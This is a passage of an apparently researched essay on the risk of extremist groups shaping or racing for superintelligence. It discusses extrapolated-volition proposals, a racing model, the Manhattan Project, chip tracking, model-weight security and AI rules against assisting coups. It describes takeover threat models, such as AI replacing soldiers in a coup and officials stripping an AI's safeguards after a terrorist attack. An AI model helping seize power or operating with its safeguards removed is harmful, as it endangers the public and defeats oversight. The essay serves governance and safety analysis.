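Simply adding up preferences lets the minority win because it cares so much more. Treating "yes" more sceptically than "no" reverses the result, but this does not help if the AI extrapolates only the minority's values, because nobody is left to object.

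The enemies themselves would presumably object as strongly as anyone could. If they were 5% of humanity and their objection also had a strength of 8, the total objection would rise to about 0.83 and prevail even in the simple sum. A weak objection is more likely when the victims have no vote. Yudkowsky worried about a case like this, in which 80% of people turn out to be selfish at heart. They would not vote to send themselves to hell, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He considered this a real possibility but still refused to design the AI to prevent it, because he thought that fixing the result in advance would amount to taking over the world.

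On his later page, Yudkowsky is more hopeful about victims who have no vote. He argues that if most people gained little from hurting animals, a small minority that cared intensely about animals should be able to protect them.

He also had a reason to expect kindness to add up more easily than hatred. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. wanted much the same thing. This is more reassuring about enemies of similar size than about a small group that nearly everyone despises. It is also less reassuring about a general wish to punish "evil people", which many people can share because each can assume the phrase means someone else.

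The protection in the table is also less secure than it looks. Two days after writing his rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that they might make the programmers' original design too hard to replace. He came to see them as rules humanity might choose later, and wanted the starting design to let a strong enough majority rewrite it entirely.

Other ways of combining wishes could give the cruellest participants extraordinary power. In one proposed bargaining method, everyone negotiates knowing that if the talks fail, a randomly chosen participant will become dictator. Suppose 99% of participants would build a heaven and 1% would build a hell, and that to the 99%, heaven is worth 1 and hell is worth −100. For the 99%, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% the entire future in return for a promise not to build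 hell.

Thomas Cederborg pointed out this problem, and in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it ruled out the method. He added that anyone who could miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to build this kind of AI. He now says nobody should try it with their first powerful AI.

### Fred and Steve

The minority in the example had kept its hatred through extrapolation. Yudkowsky used another story about Fred to explain why many people might not.

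In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up this justification. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the murder, so the AI concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky rated this a medium-distance conclusion.

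Knowledge alone would undermine many extremist aims. Nazis claimed that a Jewish conspiracy had caused Germany's defeat in 1918, and the leader of the Taiping Rebellion believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. A Nazi who knew everything a superintelligence knew could not still believe in the conspiracy, and a plan to defend Germany from it would make no sense to him. But if he had hated Jews before he believed the theory, he might find another excuse for his hatred.

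Dogmatism could also reduce an extremist's influence on the AI. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called such a volition muddled. A suicide attacker who refuses to hear any criticism of his leader's promises, but would be appalled to learn that they were false, is in much the same position. His wish would then count for less, provided the AI was also considering other people's wishes.

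The weakness of the story is that Fred already disapproves of his hatred. If he instead admired ruthless men and was ashamed of his occasional pity for Steve, an AI that made him more like the person he wished to be would make him more willing to kill. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* similarly notes that some people with cruel impulses would get rid of them if they could, while others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness.

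### A theocratic leader in 2040

Many fanatics may be like the second Fred. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, they may wish to be more devout, unwavering and zealous rather than more open-minded, and may see no reason for new knowledge to change their beliefs.

Althaus and co-authors imagine that in 2040 the leader of a theocratic state gets a superintelligence that serves his idealised preferences. He has overseen the torture and execution of thousands and sponsored terrorists around the world. He has let guards rape female political prisoners before their execution because he believes this ensures their damnation. His life suggests that he cares about enforcing his interpretation of his religion but very little about finding out whether it is right. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and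 that his enemies were largely right. The authors ask whether an AI acting in his interests would instead spare him this and change the world to fit his beliefs.

This part of the argument is not entirely convincing, because it confuses what would comfort the leader with what he would want if he knew the truth. An AI following Yudkowsky's plan could predict that he would be horrified if he were fully informed. It could then free the prisoners without correcting his false beliefs.

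The order in which the AI makes its improvements is a more serious problem. If it adds knowledge first, the modelled leader may discover that his interpretation is false and stop wishing to be more zealous. If it first asks him which changes he would accept, he may refuse any that could weaken his convictions, and then he would never gain that knowledge. Yudkowsky gives some support to both orders. He lists knowledge first, but he also says that the AI should ask early on which of a person's desires that person would want it to include. He would also allow programmers to try a second order if the first produces no agreement. Here the programmers would work for the leader, and their choice of order might determine whether the country becomes free or a permanent theocracy.

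Informing people more fully before an AI acts on their wishes might also fail, because a person can learn every fact and still want his enemies to suffer. In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Holden Karnofsky doubted that an AI would be safe merely because it did what a better-informed user would have asked. He thought some people who intend to do very nasty things would still intend to if they knew more.

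Many people who are not fanatics also resist evidence. Althaus and co-authors cite research in which about 20% of people in Western societies did not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, more than half of Iranians and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. People who agree may be expressing loyalty, or a belief that real science and real religion never conflict, and most of them harm nobody. But their answers suggest that many peaceful people would object to an AI that assumed they would improve by revising their faith.

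### Why people leave extremist movements

Nobody can test idealised reflection, but some extremists do change, and researchers have studied why. *Why They Leave* (Altier et al., 2017) analysed 87 autobiographical accounts of involvement in terrorist groups. People less often left because they had stopped believing in the cause than because they were disillusioned with the group's strategy, had fallen out with its leaders or members, disliked their daily tasks or were exhausted.

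The psychologist John Horgan interviewed 29 former terrorists and found that almost all had given up violence but most still held the views behind it. Researchers therefore distinguish disengagement, a change in behaviour, from deradicalisation, a change in belief. An AI that extrapolated the values of one of these men might find that he no longer wanted to plant bombs himself but would be glad for the AI to do something similar.

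Other people change more deeply. Derek Black, whose father founded the white nationalist website Stormfront, was a rising figure in the movement before going to college in Florida. A Jewish student there invited Black to weekly Sabbath dinners, and friends spent many hours going through the evidence for and against white nationalist claims. Black publicly renounced the movement in 2013. Black's change, which is famous because it is unusual, is about as close as real life comes to extrapolation, since it involved new knowledge, plenty of time and growing up in different company.

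Former extremists can also resemble the first Fred. Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists for *Addicted to Hate* (2017) and found that many still had unwanted hostile thoughts and physical reactions. An AI that served the people they wished to be would ignore these reactions. We don't know how many wanted to be free of their hatred while they were still active members.

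Sometimes a group's whole leadership changes its doctrine. Gama'a al-Islamiyya, an Islamist group that fought the Egyptian government in the 1990s, declared a ceasefire in 1997, and its imprisoned leaders later published books that made religious arguments against their earlier violence. They had time in prison to read and argue, but they had also lost, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the change.

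These cases show that some committed extremists can be persuaded, and Althaus and co-authors agree that many can reform. But the cases are a poor guide to how many would, because people who write memoirs or talk to researchers are mostly those who left. Many left because of defeat, exhaustion or bad leadership, none of which a ruler would experience if their superintelligence kept winning. On the other hand, members of violent groups have little free time and hear few opposing arguments, so the rarity of changed beliefs may reflect their circumstances more than what they would think under better ones. Some people also join extremist groups after a great deal of reading and thought, so reflection doesn't always lead away from extremism.

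### Whether anyone's values would agree

Ordinary people's values might also diverge from one another if an AI extrapolated them far enough. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's warning that an AI with slightly wrong values could destroy nearly everything worth having, and asks why the same would not apply to a human with slightly different values.

Moral views that lead to similar choices in everyday life can lead to very different ones for someone with unlimited power. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares such views to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the map. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian would both give to charity, perhaps the same one. With a superintelligence, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might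 empty it of life to prevent suffering.

Reflection may not bring extremists' values closer to other people's. Failed predictions give people a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, but nothing comparable happens when they hold bad values. People also start with conflicting impulses, which they can reconcile in many ways. Someone who belongs to a harsh religious or political tradition but is kind to outsiders could become more consistent by giving up either the harshness or the kindness. Carlsmith calls the idea that most humans would converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

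He thinks some people would be more dangerous than others with a superintelligence, and that a great many would use it far better than an AI that wanted only paperclips. But he points out that societies have never depended on their members sharing the same ultimate values. We live with our neighbours partly because none of them can become an all-powerful dictator, so we never find out what they would do with that power. Even if an extremist group's values improved greatly, it might still not be safe to give the group sole control of a superintelligence.

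Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about these problems for many years, is pessimistic for a different reason. He thinks morality is largely a status game, in which people adopt the values that earn them respect in their group. Talking about this openly tends to lower a person's status, so discussions of ethics usually leave it out. He worries that AI researchers imagine everyone as a kind of moral philosopher who suspects they are confused and wants to find out what is right, when only a small fraction of people are like this.

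If he is right, an extremist's values would depend heavily on whose respect the AI imagined him seeking. An ISIS fighter extrapolated alongside people of every background might lose interest in punishing apostates once it no longer impressed anyone. If the AI extrapolated only ISIS, its members might keep competing to be the most severe, and "growing up together" would make them worse. Status may affect what people profess more than what they want, and almost everyone may care a little about other people's happiness, but people who cared a little about others have committed many atrocities in the name of morality.

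Dai suspects that people could agree on how to reflect only after a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should work. The solution would have to convince everyone. A fanatic who believes he has an infallible book is not looking for such a solution and might not recognise one.

### Including extremists in a shared decision

A group that controlled a superintelligence would have to decide whose volition to extrapolate, and it could make a respectable-sounding case for extrapolating only its own. In the discussion of his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith pointed out that builders could reason that if it is right to share power with the rest of humanity, their extrapolated selves will discover this and share it. If it is wrong, they will be glad they didn't give it away.

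Dai replied that other people would not trust the builders to share, so the plan would invite conflict from the start. He also thought individuals and small groups who try to work out morality by themselves have a bad record, because they become wildly overconfident or get stuck. Many apparent idealists have refused to give up power once they had it. He concluded that builders who expect to share power later should share it at the beginning. This is good advice for a company, and it applies even more to a sect, because its members have usually cut themselves off from the people most likely to correct them.

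If everyone else runs the process instead, they have to decide whether to let extremists take part. Including all living people is fair and easy to explain, and nobody can complain of being left out. Althaus and co-authors add that a wide range of views may help people find moral principles that survive criticism, and that groups with different values can often trade so that each gets most of what it wants.

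They doubt that these last two benefits extend to fanatics. Someone who wants to fix his doctrine forever and silence dissent does not help others look for the truth, and someone who regards compromise as betrayal will not trade. Yudkowsky compares people who agree on extrapolation to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both may accept an AI that weighs the evidence. Fanatics are more like a scientist who believes his figure came from an infallible authority and is offended by any attempt to measure it.

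Equal votes might not satisfy powerful people. A commenter on Yudkowsky's page objected that a rich person might want votes in proportion to present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count everyone who ever lived. Equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. An extremist group with its own superintelligence would lose even more. If it had 10,000 members, it would go from complete control to about one in every 800,000 votes. It would probably accept equal votes only if it feared losing everything or had begun to doubt itself.

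Excluding extremists has dangers too. Whoever decided who counted as an extremist could abuse that power against ordinary opponents, and the people excluded would have less to lose by fighting. Althaus and co-authors suggest a compromise that gives everyone a voice but rules out some outcomes. This seems better than excluding people by ideology. Nearly everyone could keep a vote, but not use it to authorise torture. A group whose main demand was torture would not be satisfied, but it would also reject any other arrangement that protected its victims.

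Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure that removes people only as a fallback:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out what they would jointly choose.
2. It asks whether the builders' extrapolated selves would find this tolerable. They may only accept or reject it.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again without those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power.
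4. The builders' extrapolated selves accept or reject the new result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

People whose wishes the AI removed in the third step would have little reason to complain, since they would have done the same to others. The test is also about how a person would treat outsiders, so it does not single out any religion or party.

If extremists built the AI, the procedure would probably work against them. Suppose reflection had not changed their values. They would reject humanity's choice, the AI would remove their own wishes in the next step, they would reject that result too, and the AI would shut down. This would be good for everyone else, but extremists who understood the procedure would have no reason to adopt it.

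### Fixed principles and who would choose them

If an AI followed written principles, its behaviour would not depend on what anyone would want on reflection. A rule against torture would apply whatever the theocratic leader might want after a thousand years of thought. Anthropic already trains its models to follow written principles. Althaus and co-authors think this approach looks safer than relying on idealised preferences alone, as long as reasonable people choose the principles.

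The usual objection to giving a superintelligence fixed principles is that the people who write them may be wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to provide glorious deaths in battle. People who would prefer to give it liberal democratic values might soon want to revise their definition, and would not want to be bound by the first version a million years later. He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to produce a bill of rights against the very worst outcomes, but he wanted humanity, not the programmers, to write it.

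His objection is weaker when the alternative is the extrapolated volition of a fanatic. A decent set of principles with a few mistakes would be far safer than betting that the leader of 2040 would, on reflection, want to be kind. The principles could also include a way for people to amend them later, so that mistakes need not be permanent.

But extremists can choose principles too, and any text has to be interpreted. Most Muslims and Christians find mercy in scriptures that extremists use to justify murder, so an AI trained on the same book could turn out merciful or violent depending on whose commentaries it was also trained on. Even principles that sound harmless, such as justice or the protection of the innocent, would be little safeguard if the group also defined them.

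Yudkowsky considered a compromise in which programmers choose people they consider wise and the AI extrapolates only those people's values. He disliked the idea and called it "taking over the world by proxy". He then imagined al-Qaeda's programmers doing this with their own wise men, and thought it might still work out all right. That would require the wise men to change their minds, but the programmers would probably have chosen them for holding firm to their beliefs.

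## How the prospect changes what everyone else does

An extremist group can make superintelligence more dangerous without building it. A company or government that fears such a group will build it first has a reason to hurry, and people who hurry take fewer precautions. The company or government may also give itself new powers to stop the group, and keep those powers afterwards.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

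Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* to work out how much safety competing teams would give up. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is small, the teams differ little in capability, so reducing safety can easily decide who wins.

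Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to the team than losing to a rival, so it gains *d* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *d*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens when

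*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

With two teams and a *μ* of 0.5, an enmity of 0.25 gives no risk of disaster, 0.5 gives a 50% risk, and 1 gives a 75% risk. The three cases involve the same technology and differ only in the teams' opinions of each other.

The teams themselves are worse off when they all cut corners on safety. A formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each of two teams with an enmity of 1 an expected value of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety. But either team could do better still by cutting corners while the other did not, so an agreement would be hard to keep.

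Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory, as many people would if the rival were an extremist group. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a good future was worth 100, extinction 0 and endless punishment −1,000. On the model's scale, endless punishment would be worth −10, so a team that expected it to follow a rival's victory would have an enmity of 11. If both teams had that enmity, the same formula would give a 98% risk of disaster, and the well-meaning team would be as reckless as the extremists.

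A rival can add to the danger even after it has stopped racing. If a team chose its precautions for a race at an enmity of 1 and never learned that its only rival had given up, it would be certain to win but would still run a 75% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. As before, *s* cannot exceed 1. With two teams and a *μ* of 0.5, these equations give the following risks of disaster.

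| What the teams know | Enmity of 0.25 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 75% |
| Only their own | 73% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 83% |

A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or if it leads and sees a rival close behind. More competitors usually raise the danger too. Five teams that knew nobody's capability and had an enmity of 1 would run a 90% risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust, merging projects and favouring kinds of research in which recklessness brings little advantage.

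### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. In the model, every team feels the same enmity and chooses its precautions once. In a real race, a company might fear an extremist group far more than the group fears the company, and both could change their plans along the way.

For a race against extremists, the model's most serious omission is deliberate harm. It counts any AI that does what its builders want as a success, even if an extremist group wins and uses its AI to hurt people. The model also leaves out attacks by a losing team on the winner. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a military or terrorist organisation that was falling behind might use its unfinished technology in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

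The finding about information may not hold if teams can make agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, the firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. Not knowing each other's capabilities may keep rivals calm if they never talk, but a firm that has promised to slow down needs to know whether the other is slowing down too.

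*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the basic idea. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their general willingness to take risks could not by itself explain this. The staff of an AI company have much more to lose than people playing a game, but they also have more reason to hate their opponents.

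### The race against a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Hitler would get one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the Hungarian refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on such a weapon. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and the Nazis would probably have used a bomb if they had built one.

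The hurry to build an atomic bomb led people to accept dangers they would otherwise have avoided. Enrico Fermi's team had planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction. The physicist Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the work, let them build it under the stands of a university sports ground in the city instead. He did not ask the university's president, because he expected a refusal. The reactor worked safely in December 1942. By then the German army had given up on building a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not know this.

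Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner at Los Alamos in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that this aim was a betrayal of an ally.

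Rotblat doubted that Germany could finish a bomb before the war ended, since the Americans were taking so long with far greater resources. But he kept working because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut, according to his remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. A shortcut that nobody has thought of is very hard to rule out, so this kind of fear can persist despite a lot of reassuring evidence.

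In November 1944 an American intelligence team searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. When Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren wrote in the obituary *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

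Rotblat later asked why others had stayed, since many of them had also joined because of Germany. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and they thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that together these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

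By this time many of the scientists were more worried about an arms race after the war than about Germany, according to CERN Courier, a physics magazine. Few questioned whether to continue the project. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fear of Hitler had started the project, and a design stolen from it helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949.

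People in 1939 can't fairly be blamed for not knowing how the German programme would end, but the clearer mistake was that nobody had planned to stop the project, or even seriously review it, if the German threat disappeared. A company that says it is racing to keep AI away from extremists could avoid this mistake by stating in advance what evidence would make it slow down and letting someone outside the company judge that evidence.

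Governments have made similar errors since. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Haydn Belfield and a co-author argue in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* that such fears have often been exaggerated and costly. But rivals are sometimes closer than people think. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb several years before American intelligence expected.

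### Removing safeguards to hunt terrorists

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists might help cause a catastrophe they neither planned nor wanted. After a major attack, a government might decide to use a superintelligence to find the group responsible, and might hastily remove the AI's safeguards. The AI could then become a much greater threat than the terrorists. The group would need no skill with AI, only the ability to carry out an attack frightening enough to provoke this response.

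Governments act quickly after such attacks. Within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the powers of the police and intelligence services. An AI that refused to help kill people or to spy on them without a warrant would be less useful in a manhunt, so its refusals would be among the first safeguards officials wanted to remove. The same refusals might later have stopped someone from using the AI against the public.

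Kallenborn and Ackerman also expect less dramatic kinds of harm. A government that concentrated on terrorism might neglect other dangers, or ban research it would later need to stop a pandemic. Attacks and repression could also provoke each other for years, until societies became too unstable to deal with anything else. They think terrorism would lead to human extinction in these ways only in very unusual circumstances. But a state stripping the safeguards from its own AI seems more plausible than a terrorist group building an AI, because the state would already have one.

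### "We must build it first"

Someone who wants to develop AI faster can argue that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, and that it would be better for decent people to build it than for fanatics. If the first builder could rule the world, even a small chance of fanatics building it first might seem to justify taking large risks.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines this reasoning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Supporters of racing think each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes the other side more likely to race, that speed leaves less time for caution, and that people overestimate how much the winner would gain. If they are right, racing is a mistake even for someone who cares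 only about their own side.

Yudkowsky had a different objection to the extremist example. He wanted people to remember that well-meaning researchers would probably finish first, because otherwise al-Qaeda "provides an excuse to go back to screaming about politics". He thought people enjoy arguing about enemies because human minds evolved in small tribes, where winning such arguments mattered. He said that to save humanity, they would have to ignore "a hundred tempting distractions" and work on the technical problem.

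His reply is good advice for a company deciding how fast to go. Suppose that hurrying raises the chance that the company's own AI causes extinction from 10% to 20%, and lowers the chance that extremists finish first from 1% to 0.5%. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if an extremist victory would be more than about 20 times as bad as extinction. These numbers are invented, but extremist groups are so far behind the leading companies that a delay of a few months would probably do little to improve the groups' chances.

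The reply is less convincing as a reason to ignore extremists altogether, because it depends partly on his belief that nobody could control the AI. If control is possible, that is a reason to protect AI companies from a takeover, and building the technology sooner does not protect them.

In practice, AI companies mostly worry about each other. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that making such commitments alone did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *The AI Race*. A company could give the same reason if its competitors were extremist groups.

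Making every builder's victory less frightening would reduce the pressure. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's starting goals. If a builder could prove that its AI would serve everyone, its rivals' enmity would fall and, in the race model, so would the risk. A builder that promised to serve only its own country would increase both.

Trying to build superintelligent AI first could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope that it would deter states from trying. They doubt that it would deter extremist factions, because deterrence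 works only on people who fear the consequences, so they propose keeping the means of building advanced AI away from such groups.

### Tracking chips

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the buyer and would have to report any resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. They could also time a chip's replies to signals sent from several known places. Because signals take time to travel, the delays would show the chip's location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Chips could also be designed to stop working if someone moved them without permission.

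Many advanced chips get past current American export controls. By one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), smugglers took more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, which would be enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require exporters to use some method of checking where chips are. A committee of the House of Representatives passed a version in March 2026, and in November Congress was still considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry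 Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The law might still be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version allows a year before the requirement takes effect and would accept periodic inspections as one of several methods. If inspectors come on predictable dates, a smuggler can put the chips back before each visit. Rehman, who has no legal training, would prefer random visits, as in nuclear inspections.

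Chip tracking would make it harder for a sect or a poor fanatical regime to assemble a large data centre in secret. It would do little about a group that rented computing from a cloud company, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be, so the cloud company would have to find out who its customers were. Tracking also would not stop a cell from running an open-weight model on a few machines.

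*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that export controls may also raise tensions with China and encourage it to develop its own chips. Governments might reduce this problem by treating control of AI chips as a shared interest. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither government wanted terrorists to get it.

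### Securing models and checking staff

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies protect a model's parameters from theft by giving access only to employees who need it and by using several layers of protection in case one fails. They aim to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but think stopping the most capable states would take years and drive away too many foreign researchers. North Korea's hackers might therefore get through even if these measures worked as intended.

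Althaus and co-authors cite a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that AI companies were unprepared for the most capable attackers. They also warn that security tends to suffer in wartime, when projects grow quickly and hire in a hurry. The same could happen in a commercial race. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

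Technical security does not help much against an employee who has a good reason to use the model. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to help companies investigate applicants and to share information about people whom other companies fired as serious security risks. When they wrote in 2025, American companies avoided thorough background checks partly because they feared breaking anti-discrimination laws. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested revising these laws.

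Checks for disloyal employees would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom intend to betray it, and a check correctly identifies 80% of traitors but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag four traitors and about 200 loyal employees, so only about 2% of the people flagged would be traitors. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would ruin many careers and still employ one traitor.

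The Manhattan Project made both kinds of mistake. When Rotblat asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He had met someone in Santa Fe without their approval, but for reasons unrelated to the project. He easily showed that the agents had invented conversations, and the head of intelligence admitted that the file was worthless. Meanwhile, Klaus Fuchs was working in the same laboratory and giving the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. According to Truthout's *Thoughts on making the bomb*, the project's security officers were obsessed with scientists' prewar left-wing politics. Politics had some relevance, since Fuchs was a communist, but they suspected many loyal people and still missed him.

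A company that treated Muslims, immigrants or political radicals as suspects today would probably repeat these mistakes. Almost none of the people it suspected would be extremists, and it could miss an extremist from a less suspected background. The Palm Springs bomber, for example, belonged to no religious or national movement. The people the company had insulted would also have a reason to leave or to stop reporting concerns.

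Watching what people do with the model would be fairer than guessing their beliefs, because everyone would be treated alike. A company can require two employees to approve any change to a model's training or safeguards, keep records that neither can alter, and investigate anyone who tries to get around the rule. The approval rule would fail if both employees belonged to the same faction, so a company might choose them from different teams or require an outsider's approval for the most important changes.

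### Limiting open-weight models

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that exceed certain capability thresholds, such as matching an expert virologist, because nobody can take back a published model. For models that people use through a company's servers, they would keep the strongest safeguards for anonymous accounts and let verified researchers do more. A company can also cut off a customer who misuses its model.

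No such international ban prevented the publication of highly capable models in late 2026. Moonshot, for example, published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A ban would also work only if nearly every capable developer obeyed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when any one of several actors can do something irreversible, the least cautious may decide for everyone. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did.

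Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can examine them, poor countries can use them without a foreign company's permission, and a dictator cannot cut dissidents off from them by pressuring one supplier. A ban on all capable open models would give up these benefits and leave closed companies with more power. A narrow ban on particular dangerous abilities would give up much less, but extremists could still use permitted models for other purposes. If an open model ever approached superintelligence, even a narrow ban would probably have to cover it, because it could do nearly everything.

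### AI that refuses to help with a coup

None of these measures would do much about people who already control an AI company or a government. Some past coups failed because soldiers or officials refused to carry out orders. Replacing those soldiers and officials with an AI would remove this obstacle, unless the AI could also refuse.

Althaus and co-authors describe Forethought's proposal that the written rules for a model's behaviour should forbid it to assist a coup, even if company executives or government officials order it to. Companies would publish these rules so that outsiders could object to them, and auditors would look for secret loyalties to particular people. More than one group would have access to the most capable systems, so that nobody could use a temporary monopoly to seize power.

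Some safeguards against a coup already exist. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that directs its Claude models not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The audits and board oversight in the September accord could also help, if the auditors are independent and know what to look for. But board oversight is weak if the people planning the coup control the board, and because the accord is voluntary, it would do little to stop a government that had decided to ignore it.

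An AI also has to judge whether a seizure of power is illegitimate. Althaus and co-authors mention AIs that follow the law, since coups are illegal by definition. But Hitler became chancellor lawfully in January 1933, and in March the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without it. The Nazis had arrested or threatened many of the deputies who would have voted against it. An AI that looked only at the text of the law might have obeyed him from then on. It would also need to check whether opponents could still speak, vote and go to court.

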